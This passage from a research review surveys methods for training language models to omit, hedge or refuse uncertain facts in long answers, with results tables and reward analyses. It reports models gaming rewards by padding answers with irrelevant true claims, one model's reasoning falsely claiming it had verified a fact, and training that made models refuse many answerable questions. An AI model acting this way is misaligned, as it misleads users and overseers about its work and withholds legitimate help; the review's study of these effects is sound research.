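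α = τ(1 − p(correct)/p(top)),

where p(top) is the probability of the model's favourite fragment and τ is a cap, set to 0.5. Suppose the training text gives Elling's year of birth, and the model assigns 0.1 to the correct next fragment and 0.4 to its favourite. Then α = 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375, so the target is 62.5% for the correct fragment and 37.5% for the reject token. An extra penalty discourages rejection when the model's own prediction is right.

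As the model writes, the software keeps eight candidate continuations and penalises those where the reject token has a high probability. The model doesn't output the token itself. Unlike the probes discussed earlier, the token's probability flags a doubtful fragment before the model writes it.

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-3-8B, SEAL raised biography precision from 25.0% to 29.8% and correct claims per biography from 13.9 to 17.7. F1 at 48 on LongFact rose from 64.5 to 67.2. Short-form accuracy rose from 64.1% to 66.5% on TriviaQA and from 32.3% to 39.0% on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. Before any fine-tuning, the model's biography precision was 33.1%, with 29.3 correct claims per biography, so SEAL recovered a little over half of the precision lost in ordinary fine-tuning but only about a quarter of the lost correct claims.

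Huang and colleagues trained separate models on short and long answers, so these gains don't show transfer between formats. They also let the model output the reject token, which triggered a refusal. This beat R-Tuning on short questions, but they didn't test it on paragraphs.

### Training on what the model believes

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) asks whether the claims in training data should be true or merely believed by the model. For each subject, the researchers sampled ten answers from a model and split them into claims. One filter kept claims supported by a reference document. The other used a probe on the model's activations to keep claims the model appeared to believe. Another language model then combined the remaining claims into a new answer, or the researchers used a refusal if no claims remained. For a fair comparison, they kept the same number of claims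 for each subject under every method.

These are the biography results for Mistral-7B-Instruct:

| Training data | Precision | Claims per written answer | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Model's own claims, chosen at random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Model's own claims, supported by a document | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
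| Model's own claims, accepted by the probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

Training on claims the model believed worked best, even though more of them were false than in the document-checked set. But training on randomly chosen claims produced about half of the same improvement over the untrained model, so much of the improvement came from shorter answers and refusals. The answers also lost much of their content. Multiplying precision by length suggests that a written biography went from about 19 true and 44 false claims to 8 true and 2 or 3 false.

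The claims also became vaguer. In a comparison of about 100 claims on which the filters disagreed, claims that only the probe accepted tended to be less detailed than claims that only the document supported. A broader comparison of claim lengths was consistent with this in most cases. A model can be surer of a general claim than of a specific one, so choosing claims the model believes also favors general ones.

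The gains in precision carried over to new subjects, but the refusals often didn't. After training on biographies, Mistral's precision on plot summaries was 59.7%, up from 13.6% without training. It refused 2.5% of those requests, compared with 32.2% after training on plots, and it refused no medical requests. If refusals don't reliably transfer from one kind of long answer to another, there is less reason to expect them to transfer from short answers to long ones.

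### Learning self-restraint

Piché, Milios and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can learn self-restraint through iterative self-reflection*, also let the model judge its own claims, but they check whether its answers agree with one another instead of reading its activations. The model writes several answers, estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and then writes new answers using the claims it rated likely to be true. The researchers score each response by applying the penalty proposed for short questions to every false claim, with a target accuracy ρ as the threshold. The model should therefore refuse when it expects less than a fraction ρ of its best answer to be true. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring response.

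On biographies, this supervised version of Llama 2 7B reached 90% accuracy, up from 45%, and refused 73% of requests. Averaged over all requests, true claims fell from about 6.1 to 3.5 and false ones from 7.4 to 0.4, a large reduction in errors relative to the true content lost.

The biographies it did write still had about 14 claims each. The average of 3.9 claims per request is lower because it includes the refusals. Piché and colleagues also found that most of their models didn't adjust the number of claims to the subject's popularity. Instead, the models mainly varied whether they answered, and their answers became less specific. One model gave the exact dates of a battle before training, but afterwards named only the sides and the war, which was more accurate.

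Models can even give a vague answer when they should refuse. The supervised Llama model always declined to answer questions about invented historical events. Versions trained with preferences or reinforcement learning seldom declined, perhaps because they had learned that general statements were safe.

### A direct comparison in 2026

Becker and colleagues also compared several of these approaches using the same 3,468 conversations and the same training settings.

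- FLAME replaces the example answers to factual questions with answers from the base model.
- UNIT-cut removes claims to which the model assigns a low probability in context.
- Evidence Rewrite starts with the base model's own answers and keeps only the claims that Wikipedia supports.
- Recall Rewrite starts with the original answers and asks the base model five questions about each factual claim, sampling two answers to each. It keeps the claim if at least two questions produce an answer that supports it and no more than two produce one that contradicts it. A second model then rewrites the response without the rejected claims.

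The table shows Qwen 3 4B's results on 500 biography requests. The numbers of unsupported claims are calculated from the published percentages, which leave out claims the evidence couldn't settle.

| Training | Refused | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0% |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% |
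| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |

UNIT-cut comes closest to selective omission. It removed about a third of the unsupported claims and almost none of the supported ones, and it hardly ever refused. Recall Rewrite had the highest precision, but it refused half of the requests. Becker and colleagues say that almost all of these refusals were for requests about people about whom the ordinary model hallucinated.

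The 302 refusals in Recall Rewrite's training data explain much of its lead. When trained with only 100 refusals, the model refused 66 biographies and its precision was 43.9%, slightly below UNIT-cut's. On 500 entities from *WILDHALLUCINATIONS*, this model was more precise than UNIT-cut (82.8% against 81.2%) but made a quarter fewer supported claims.

Recall Rewrite also raised OLMo 3 7B's biography precision from 37.3% to 47.3%, while refusals rose from 3 to 120. Further stages of training can have a similar effect. The OLMo developers' own version, trained with preferences and reinforcement learning, reached 51.8% precision with 229 refusals.

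Becker and colleagues also tested refusals on separate questions, including a set in which half had a random noun replaced with a made-up concept. Qwen trained with Recall Rewrite declined 79% of those altered questions, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. But the published scores imply that it also declined about 47% of the answerable questions, up from 24%. It refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, most of them for creative writing. The training made the model more cautious in general, and only partly better at recognising what it couldn't answer.

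### Leaving a fact out and saying so

Most of these methods teach omission, vagueness or whole-answer refusal. In Recall Rewrite's training data, one original answer said that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The base model always gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, so the rewritten answer dropped the figure. Another rewrite changed the pound of vegetation a groundhog eats each day to "a modest amount". Neither rewrite indicates that anything is missing. A model trained on such examples may learn not to invent Elling's year of birth, but it won't learn to tell the reader that it doesn't know the year.

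Wu and colleagues' alternative, UNIT, keeps the original answer and adds a section at the end that lists the claims the model is unsure of. The training labels come from the same kind of probability score that UNIT-cut uses to delete claims. The trained models predicted that score fairly well, but their warnings were poor at finding errors. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of false claims flagged and the share of true claims left unflagged, was between 50% and 55%, where 50% is chance. Even with the best possible threshold, the score itself would reach only about 62%.

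The score helped UNIT-cut remove a third of errors even though it is weak at finding them. Deleting doubtful claims from thousands of training answers can teach a model to avoid the kinds of detail it tends to get wrong, even if many of the deletions are mistaken. A warning, however, has to identify the right claim in the answer the user is reading. If UNIT flags Elling's employer and misses her year of birth, the reader is worse off than with no warning.

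## Reinforcement learning and preference training for factual long answers

With a claim scorer such as VeriScore, a model can be trained on its own answers, so nobody has to choose text in advance to match what it knows. The model answers the same request several times, the scorer counts the supported claims in each answer, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. But the model learns whatever raises the score, and leaving Marta Elling's year of birth out of her biography is only one way to do that.

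### Preference pairs from claim scores

The simplest method ranks a model's answers by factual precision and uses the best and worst as a preference pair. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) first tried this on biographies with Llama 2 7B, and precision rose from 37.9% to 41.6%. They also took preferred answers from a version of the model that could look facts up. Those answers were much more accurate (55.4%), but training on them cut the model's own precision from 35.7% to 23.5%. As in supervised fine-tuning, training on true details the model didn't know led it to invent others.

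The full FLAME method, tested on Llama 2 70B, starts with supervised training on the model's own answers to factual requests, then uses both pairs ranked by factual precision and ordinary pairs ranked by helpfulness. Helpfulness pairs alone raised the number of false claims per biography from 26.8 to 35.0. Factuality pairs alone lowered it to 23.9, but the model then won only 40.8% of comparisons with the helpfulness-trained one. FLAME produced 28.5 false claims and slightly more true ones than helpfulness training (25.9 against 24.6), and won 51.2% of the comparisons.

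*FactAlign* also labels individual sentences. A sentence counts as good if the average precision of its statements exceeds a threshold, and the training loss combines these labels with one for the whole answer. This is closer to abstaining claim by claim, because the model gets a signal about which sentence was wrong. When Amatya and colleagues tested the released model on 190 LongFact prompts, it averaged 12.0 unsupported and 32.4 supported claims per answer, compared with 14.7 and 30.5 for the model it started from. Their own smaller retraining, which left out the general-purpose data in the original mix, scored below its starting point.

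### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

Preference pairs go stale as the model changes. Online reinforcement learning scores new answers throughout training, which requires a fast scorer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cut VeriScore's time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering, and scored only the answer. With S supported claims out of T, the reward is

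R = S/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + S) + μW,

where W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The first term is precision with an extra 1 in the denominator, so it favours the longer of two equally precise answers, even when λ is 0. At 80% precision, an answer with 4 supported claims out of 5 scores 4/6 = 0.67, and one with 40 out of 50 scores 40/51 = 0.78.

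This term also sets a threshold for adding a claim, equal to the term's current value, S/(T + 1). Adding a claim raises the term's expected value when the claim's probability of being supported exceeds that threshold. If Elling's biography has exactly six claims, all supported, the term is 6/7 = 0.86, so the model should leave out the prize, which it gets right 40% of the time. If she were so obscure that every claim had a 20% chance of being supported, one guess would score 0.10 on average, ten would score 0.18 and fifty would score 0.20. An honest refusal contains no claims and scores 0. The less a model knows about a subject, the lower the threshold for guessing, and this term never makes refusing worthwhile.

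Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tested several weights for the other two terms. The table shows averages across six sets of long-form prompts. The win rate is measured against the original model, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision term only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
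| With detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| With relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| With both (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| With both (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model in the third row has the highest precision but the lowest win rate. It padded its answers with true but general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes identified him as an immigration attorney, said that details of his work weren't readily available, and then listed facts about immigration law. The main model therefore uses the relevance term and sets the detail weight to zero. On biographies, its precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, and its number of supported claims rose from 10.3 to 14.8.

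Preference training on the same kind of prompts reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but a win rate of only 37.8%. Only part of that difference comes from training online. The preference pairs were chosen for precision and similar length, not for relevance, so the closest comparison is training with the precision-only reward, which had a win rate of 43.5%. The relevance term in the reward accounts for the remaining 11 points.

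In one published example, about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model named the wrong founder and made up a number of yearly emergency visits. The trained model left out both and described the emergency department only as one of the city's busiest. Its answer doesn't indicate that details are missing. Its reasoning before the answer includes the claim "I've verified it before" about the hospital's address, though the model had no way to look anything up.

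### One error and the reward is zero

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a binary retrieval-augmented reward. A verifier compares the whole answer with passages from web pages collected in advance. The reward is 0 if the verifier finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise.

The table compares this reward with the first term of the previous one, assuming that the evidence contradicts at least one of the four unsupported claims in Elling's original biography.

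| Answer | S | T | S/(T + 1) | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original biography | 6 | 10 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Four unsupported claims omitted | 6 | 6 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Nationality and employer only | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Whole-answer refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Twenty true facts about hydrology | 20 | 20 | 0.95 | 1 |

Adding a claim can never raise the binary reward. If six independent claims each have a 95% chance of surviving the check, the expected reward is 0.74. Adding a seventh claim, the one about the prize, with a 40% chance, cuts it to 0.29. Doubtful claims lower the expected reward so much because a single failure cancels the credit for everything else. But with this reward alone, a model could earn full marks by refusing every request.

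The reason to keep writing comes from a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Training maximises the average of

r − β × KL,

where r is the reward, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution has a simple form: each answer's new probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β). With β at 0.001, an answer that earns 1 gains a factor of e^1000 over one that earns 0. The ideal model therefore behaves like the original with every contradicted answer removed.

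Suppose the original model writes a 20-claim biography 90% of the time and a 5-claim biography 10% of the time, and the long version has a 1% chance of no contradiction while the short version has a 60% chance. Among the answers with no contradiction, the short version makes up 0.06/(0.06 + 0.009), or 87%. On a short question that the original model answers correctly 90% of the time, wrongly 5% and declines 5%, the ideal model would be right 95% of the time and still decline 5%. If the original is right 10% of the time, wrong 80% and declines 10%, the ideal model would decline half the time. It therefore abstains more on questions that the original model got wrong more often, although a correct answer never earns a higher reward than "I don't know".

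In practice, training stops well short of this ideal, and the strength of the penalty, β, matters. In one experiment with β at 0.001, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers, and raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The main runs used 0.003 for Qwen3-4B and 0.001 for Qwen3-8B, so the experiment presumably used the smaller model. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training if any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

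These are the long-form results for Qwen3-8B. The two middle columns give the percentage of claims the evidence didn't support, and AlpacaEval tests general answer quality.

| Training | Biographies | WildHallucinations | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 47.6 | 54.7 |
| Preference pairs | 66.9 | 39.8 | 53.0 |
| VeriScore reward | 51.7 | 29.5 | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 45.8 | 29.2 | 53.9 |

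The claim counts are more impressive than the percentages. The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, while unsupported claims fell from about 21 to 5. This is much closer to selective omission than most of the supervised methods came, although averages can hide a mixture of refusals and full biographies. Chen, Asai and colleagues say the model sometimes admits uncertainty about a person or fact in long answers, but they don't report how often.

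The comparison with the VeriScore reward is less decisive than it looks. The two rewards are practically tied on WildHallucinations, and the large difference is on AlpacaEval. The VeriScore baseline was trained for about 1,000 steps instead of 2,000 because answer quality was already dropping. Its description mentions no relevance term, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also saw quality fall without one. *Only Say What You Know*, which uses both rewards as baselines, describes the continuous one as including detail and relevance.

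The binary reward also misses some fabrications, because the verifier's instructions give full marks to information that the passages don't mention. If no page gives Elling's year of birth, the model can invent any year without penalty. Song and colleagues' hand-labelled claims showed that such gaps are common. Dropping prompts with fewer than three web pages reduces the problem but also removes the most obscure subjects from training. Even so, the model's unsupported claims fell sharply under a stricter test that required support, so it evidently learned to do more than avoid contradictions.

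### Abstention on short questions, and where it came from

The same training made Qwen3-8B abstain more often on short questions. The published rates imply that, for every hundred PopQA questions, right answers fell from 20 to 18 and wrong answers from 71 to 27, while abstentions rose from 8 to 55. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, abstentions rose from 1 to about 28 per hundred, while wrong answers fell by 22 and right answers by about 5. When the prompt required an answer, accuracy on both sets was slightly higher than before training, so the training hadn't erased the facts from the model.

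Whether this is transfer depends on the training prompts. They came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots. GPT-4.1 selected those whose responses contained checkable facts, and the researchers added no separate set of short questions. Neither PopQA nor GPQA was a source of training data, so the abstention did carry over to new kinds of question. But real users ask short factual questions too, and the paper doesn't report how many of the selected prompts were short factual questions. The exact selection criteria are also unknown, because the appendix prints the claim-verification prompt in place of the selection prompt.

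The result therefore shows transfer from ordinary chat to question benchmarks, not a clean transfer from paragraphs to short answers. Elling's biography would need transfer in the opposite direction. The result agrees with *UNCLE*, where training on long answers raised abstention on short questions more readily than the reverse. The short-question tests also included an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The original model seldom followed the same instruction, so training made the difference, but the tests don't show whether the trained model would abstain without it.

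### Training on both formats at once

Wang and colleagues train on both short and long answers, so they rely less on transfer between the two. The study is poor evidence of transfer because the long-form reward favoured the model's refusals to write biographies, but its data and ablations are informative about long-form training itself.

The short-form part combines TriviaQA with mathematics problems, a quarter of which have no answer. One long-form part contains questions about documents in the prompt. The other contains TriviaQA questions rewritten as open-ended requests, and includes only questions that MiMo-7B, one of the two models trained, answered correctly in some but not all of eight tries. The model therefore trains on subjects it has partly learned, as it has with Elling. The judge checks each claim against documents that aren't given to the model. Unlike the training by Chen,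 Asai and colleagues, this training has no penalty for drifting from the original model.

On SimpleQA, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, and its right answers fell from 2.7% to 1.8%. On TriviaQA, which resembles the training data, wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9% and right answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. The model quickly learned to refuse. MiMo's wrong answers dropped within about 40 steps, and most of its gain in accuracy came later.

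The long-form gains depend on the subject. Qwen's biographies kept their true claims and lost most of the false ones. On LongFact, where Qwen was already 90% accurate, accuracy rose to 97.3% but claims per answer fell from 22.6 to 14.7, a loss of about six true claims and two false ones. The share of biography requests with no factual error rose from 5% to 44%, but this measure counts refusals as correct. If about 30% of requests were refused, only about 14% produced a biography without a mistake.

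Wang and colleagues varied several parts of the training:

- **Checking the reasoning.** Scoring every claim in the model's reasoning improved answers about supplied documents but made LongFact answers worse, perhaps because the judge treated tentative steps as false claims. Scoring a short summary of the reasoning gave more balanced results than scoring the full reasoning or none of it.
- **Rewarding more claims.** Comparing the number of claims with the original model's made answers longer, but gave the lowest accuracy on all three long-form tests.
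- **Rewarding richer answers.** A judge that compared answers with the original model's for richness didn't increase the number of claims, possibly because it kept preferring the shorter, more accurate ones.
- **Partial credit.** Replacing the all-or-nothing reward with the share of supported claims gave slightly better claim accuracy and made little difference to the share of answers without errors.

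The last result seems to conflict with the idea that a binary reward is better in itself. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that three alternatives to their reward damaged answer quality, including one that converted VeriScore to a binary reward at a threshold of 0.5. The advantage of their reward may instead come from judging the answer as a whole and from the drift penalty.

Counting claims is a crude way to reward completeness because any true claim counts. Two other designs specify what an answer should cover. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning (2025)* prepares a checklist of facts for each question before training and penalises excessive length. *From Refuse to Richness (2026)* compares an all-or-nothing support reward with versions that add general measures of detail and relevance or a rubric for the requested content. A checklist would give no credit for facts about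 hydrology in Elling's biography. But it would again encourage guessing if it included a fact the model hasn't learned and admitting the gap brought no reward.

### Three methods on one benchmark

Published gains are hard to compare because each method uses its own model, data and scorer. Amatya and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model separately with FLAME, FactAlign and the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, and compared the results on a common benchmark. None of the three methods made the model's long answers clearly more accurate.

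| Training | Claims per biography | Supported | Biography precision | Alpaca-Fact precision | SimpleQA declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 61.8% | 81.2% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 62.1% | 85.1% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 59.8% | 81.3% |
| Reasoning reward | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 62.4% | 41.4% |

The reasoning reward produced one statistically significant improvement, a 0.017 gain in F1 on biographies after a filter had removed irrelevant claims. This gain disappeared when the target number of claims changed from 20 to 23.

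The last column is more relevant to transfer. After training for factual long answers, the model declined half as many SimpleQA questions. Its correct answers rose from 3.4% to 5.2%, but its wrong answers rose from 15% to 53%. On TruthfulQA, it declined more questions (37%, up from 11%), and its correct answers fell from 42% to 23%. Both changes were already present after the supervised stage, in which the model learned from 3,000 long answers with reasoning, so the reward did not cause them. Training on a few thousand long examples can therefore raise or lower abstention on short questions.

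True but irrelevant claims earn reward, as the answer about the garden designer Diego Suarez showed. That answer came from a first run without the relevance term, but the term alone can't fix the problem because it adds at most 0.1 to the reward. Elling's original biography, with 6 supported claims out of 10, would earn at most 0.65 with the full relevance bonus, while twenty facts about hydrology would earn 0.95 with no bonus.

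There is less evidence that this run taught the model to pad its answers. Supported but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of its biographies, and the range across all methods that wrote full-length answers was 36% to 46%. The original experiments provide stronger evidence of padding, because the win rate fell as the number of supported claims rose.

The table is not enough to conclude that the methods don't work. Amatya and colleagues ran the reasoning reward for 400 steps, about 11% of the original training, and trained a small adapter instead of all the model's weights. They had predicted a gain far below the published one. The average reward hardly rose during the run, so the model had barely begun to learn the rewarded behaviour. Their version of FLAME reused training answers from Llama 2 70B, although FLAME is meant to train a model on its own answers. Each method also had only one training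 run, on one 8B model.

In a separate reproduction closer to the original FLAME, Amatya and colleagues trained a 70B model whose biography precision was 2.6 points higher than under standard training, compared with 5.6 in the original paper. The model won 37.7% of helpfulness comparisons, compared with 51.2% in the original, so the claim that the method improves precision without reducing helpfulness did not hold up. Amatya and colleagues had to use replacements for the unreleased reward models and a retired judge model, so they can't say why the results differ.

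### What a hedge earns

All of these rewards can teach a model to leave out Elling's year of birth, but they give it little reason to tell the reader that it doesn't know the year. "I don't know when she was born" contains no claim about her life, so it adds nothing to S or T. Under the binary reward, saying this is as safe as leaving the year out, and the drift penalty then favours whatever the original model usually did.

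The extraction prompt that Chen, Asai and colleagues used for their VeriScore reward extracts the factual content from statements hedged with phrases such as "may be" and "could be". If the date were wrong, the score would therefore penalize "Elling may have been born in 1953" as much as stating the date outright, and a model trained on that score would learn to omit the sentence.

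## Training models to hedge in words

Rewards that count claims give a model no credit for hedging, but hedges are useful to readers. Someone who reads that Marta Elling was probably born in Bergen knows to check the claim before printing it. Two methods from 2024 train models to express uncertainty in ordinary paragraphs. Linguistic calibration rewards a model based on how well a reader can use its paragraph to answer a question. LoGU edits hedges into the model's own answers and trains the model on the result.

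### Rewarding what a reader can predict

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) call a model linguistically calibrated if its readers' forecasts are calibrated. They started from trivia questions with known answers. A language model turned each question into a request for a paragraph, and Llama 2 7B, the model in training, wrote the paragraph. A reader then gave a probability to each possible answer to the original question, using only what was in the paragraph. The reward was the natural logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer.

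Human readers would be far too slow for training, so two smaller models replaced them. One listed the answers in the paragraph, and the other estimated the probability the paragraph conveyed for each.

The logarithm makes truthful hedging the best policy. Suppose there is a 70% chance that Elling was born in Bergen and a 30% chance that she was born in Oslo. The table shows the reward for conveying different probabilities.

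| Probability conveyed for Bergen | Reward if Bergen is right | Reward if Oslo is right | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| 95% | −0.05 | −3.00 | −0.93 |
| 100% | 0 | −9.21 | −2.76 |

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so Band and colleagues set a floor of 0.0001 on the probability, which gives the −9.21 in the last row. In general, if the true chance is p and the paragraph conveys q, the average reward is

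p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The slope of the expected reward, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only when q = p, which is where the expected reward is highest. A reward with this property is called a strictly proper scoring rule, and many natural rewards lack it. For example, if the reward were the probability given to the correct answer, a model that is 70% sure would get 0.58 on average by conveying 70% and 0.70 by conveying 100%, so it would do better to overstate its confidence.

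Hedging scores better than stating a guess as fact only if the paragraph also mentions the alternatives, because the reader gives no probability to answers it doesn't mention. Suppose the paragraph names only one prize for Elling, which has a 40% chance of being right. Conveying 40% would score −5.9 on average, while stating the prize as a fact would score −5.5. A further penalty for probabilities that don't add up to 1 widens the gap. Saying "I don't know which prize she won" scores worst. So this method teaches the model to express how confident it is in its guesses rather than to abstain. Band and colleagues intended this, since they consider abstaining a poor choice that leaves the reader with no candidates.

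Reinforcement learning needs a model that already hedges sometimes, so a supervised stage comes first. The base model writes eight paragraphs for each request, and Claude 2 merges them into one, with confidence statements that reflect how many of the eight made each claim. Llama then learns to write such a paragraph directly from the request.

### Results on questions and biographies

The main comparison is with a version of Llama 2 7B that Band and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning to include the correct answer, with no reward for expressing confidence. Both versions were trained only on TriviaQA. SciQ contains science exam questions, and BioASQ contains biomedical questions written by experts. The models wrote paragraphs in these tests too. The biography scores cover every claim about 500 people.

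| Test | Accuracy, factuality training | Accuracy, linguistic calibration | ECE, factuality training | ECE, linguistic calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, simulated reader | 63.3% | 64.7% | 0.367 | 0.108 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6% | 60.1% | 0.404 | 0.116 |
| SciQ | 56.1% | 56.9% | 0.439 | 0.213 |
| BioASQ | 38.0% | 38.9% | 0.620 | 0.342 |
| Biographies, per claim | 39.9% | 46.8% | 0.601 | 0.266 |

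The calibration gap looks larger than it should because, outside the human test, the researchers fixed the factuality-trained model's confidence at 1. Its calibration error (ECE) therefore equals its error rate, and almost any model that hedges would score better. The base model prompted with eight examples of hedged paragraphs is a better comparison. Its ECE on TriviaQA was 0.257, which supervised training lowered to 0.166 and reinforcement learning to 0.108. On TriviaQA, the model also used a wide range of confidence levels, and its accuracy stayed close to its stated confidence across that range, so it was not simply giving its average accuracy as its confidence in every claim.

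The biographies do test generalisation, because neither stage of training included any. But an ECE of 0.266 means stated confidence and accuracy differed by about 27 percentage points on average. Band and colleagues also attribute some of the gain in accuracy to less precise claims.

In one published example, the model wrote a biography of the Formula One designer Rory Byrne. It gave 75% confidence that he had been a chief designer for teams such as Ferrari and McLaren, and wrote that it was unsure whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. Byrne is South African. The hedge warns the reader, but a reader who relied on the biography would still put all the probability on two wrong countries.

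### How one question trains a whole paragraph

The reward depends on one short answer, yet the biographies contain hedges throughout. One reason is that the model writes only paragraphs in training, and reinforcement learning makes each whole paragraph more or less likely, including the position and wording of its hedges. Only the reader sees the short question. The model learns to express uncertainty without being asked, whereas ordinary short-form training teaches a model to abstain when someone asks about a fact.

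The main reason is probably the supervised examples rather than the reward, though, because they contain confidence statements about many different claims. In the reward stage, the request often reveals which fact the reader will need, and other claims in the model's paragraph affect the reward only by chance. One request, for example, asked for a paragraph about the classic book in which a boy hides in an apple barrel, so the title was obviously what mattered. On biographies, the factuality-trained model had an ECE of 0.601. The model had an ECE of 0.301 after the supervised stage, and reinforcement learning reduced it only to 0.266, so about nine tenths of the improvement came before the single-question reward was used.

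Linguistic calibration shows that researchers can use inexpensive short-form questions to grade long text if the model writes long text during training. It therefore isn't evidence that abstention transfers from short answers to long ones.

### Hedging the claims a model gets wrong

LoGU, from Yang and colleagues, targets both uncertainty suppression, where a model expresses too little doubt, and uncertainty misalignment, where it hedges in the wrong places. It addresses each problem in a separate training stage, and the long-form data in *UNCLE* follows the same method.

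The model first answers a request in its usual way. GPT-4o then splits the answer into claims, checks them, rewrites false ones as admissions such as "I am not sure when she was born", and combines the claims into a new answer. Hedges may make up at most 20% of the claims in the new answer, to keep it readable. Elling's biography has six supported claims and four false ones, so the new version can include only one hedge. It keeps the six supported claims, hedges one false claim and drops the other three. Supervised fine-tuning on such answers addresses suppression.

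For misalignment, the researchers also build a reversed version, which hedges a true claim and keeps the false ones. Preference training then teaches the model to prefer the corrected answer over the original, and the original over the reversed version.

The table shows the average number of claims per answer for Mistral-7B-Instruct before and after both stages. As before, a hedge counts as justified if the model gets the hedged detail wrong when asked about it directly.

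| Test | True claims | False claims | Hedges after training | Hedges justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 17.7 → 12.3 | 27.9 → 6.5 | 6.3 | 80.7% |
| LongFact | 28.4 → 21.8 | 4.6 → 2.1 | 5.4 | 54.6% |
| WildHallucinations | 20.8 → 18.9 | 8.3 → 3.5 | 4.5 | 61.8% |

Training raised the share of unhedged claims in biographies that were true from 38.8% to 65.4%. Asking the model to express uncertainty raised it only to 43.6%. Training also made the hedges more specific. The prompted model often wrote that it had no detailed information about someone's early life, while the trained one was more likely to write that it didn't know a date. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need long answers, the share of true claims rose from 71.3% to 84.3%, although the training data hadn't included ASQA.

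The method taught the model to omit claims at least as much as to hedge them. Biographies lost about 21 false claims on average but gained only about six hedges, so about fifteen false claims disappeared without a hedge in their place. This is consistent with the training data, which omits most of the false claims when there are many of them. On LongFact, where the model was already accurate, its answers lost more than six true claims and between two and three false ones.

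It is also unclear how much the model learned about its own knowledge. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on data built from Mistral's mistakes instead of its own, its accuracy on biographies fell only from 71.4% to 69.2%, and the share of justified hedges from 70.9% to 68.1%. They take the drop as evidence that the data should match the model. But most of the benefit remained, perhaps because both models get similar details wrong, or because Llama learned that dates in general are risky.

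### Do the words match the model's own uncertainty?

LoGU's hedges are all-or-nothing: a claim has one or it doesn't. More recent work asks whether stronger and weaker words correspond to how sure the model is. Researchers usually estimate a model's internal confidence in a claim, C, by sampling more answers and counting the share that don't contradict it. They then have a language model rate how decisive the claim sounds, D. An answer's faithfulness is

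F = 1 − average of |D − C|.

If Elling's biography states her prize without hedging, but only 40% of the model's other answers agree with it, that claim contributes a gap of 0.6. The standard measure, cMFG, groups answers by internal confidence and weights each group equally, so that a model that is nearly always sure can't score well just by never hedging. A model that sounds certain about everything then scores about 0.5, and a perfect match scores 1.

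By this measure, current models aren't very good at expressing their uncertainty faithfully. The best ones typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, according to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026). Liu, Caciularu and colleagues used a refined version of the measure on ten datasets in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026). Even with a prompt designed to improve faithfulness, GPT-5 averaged 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70.

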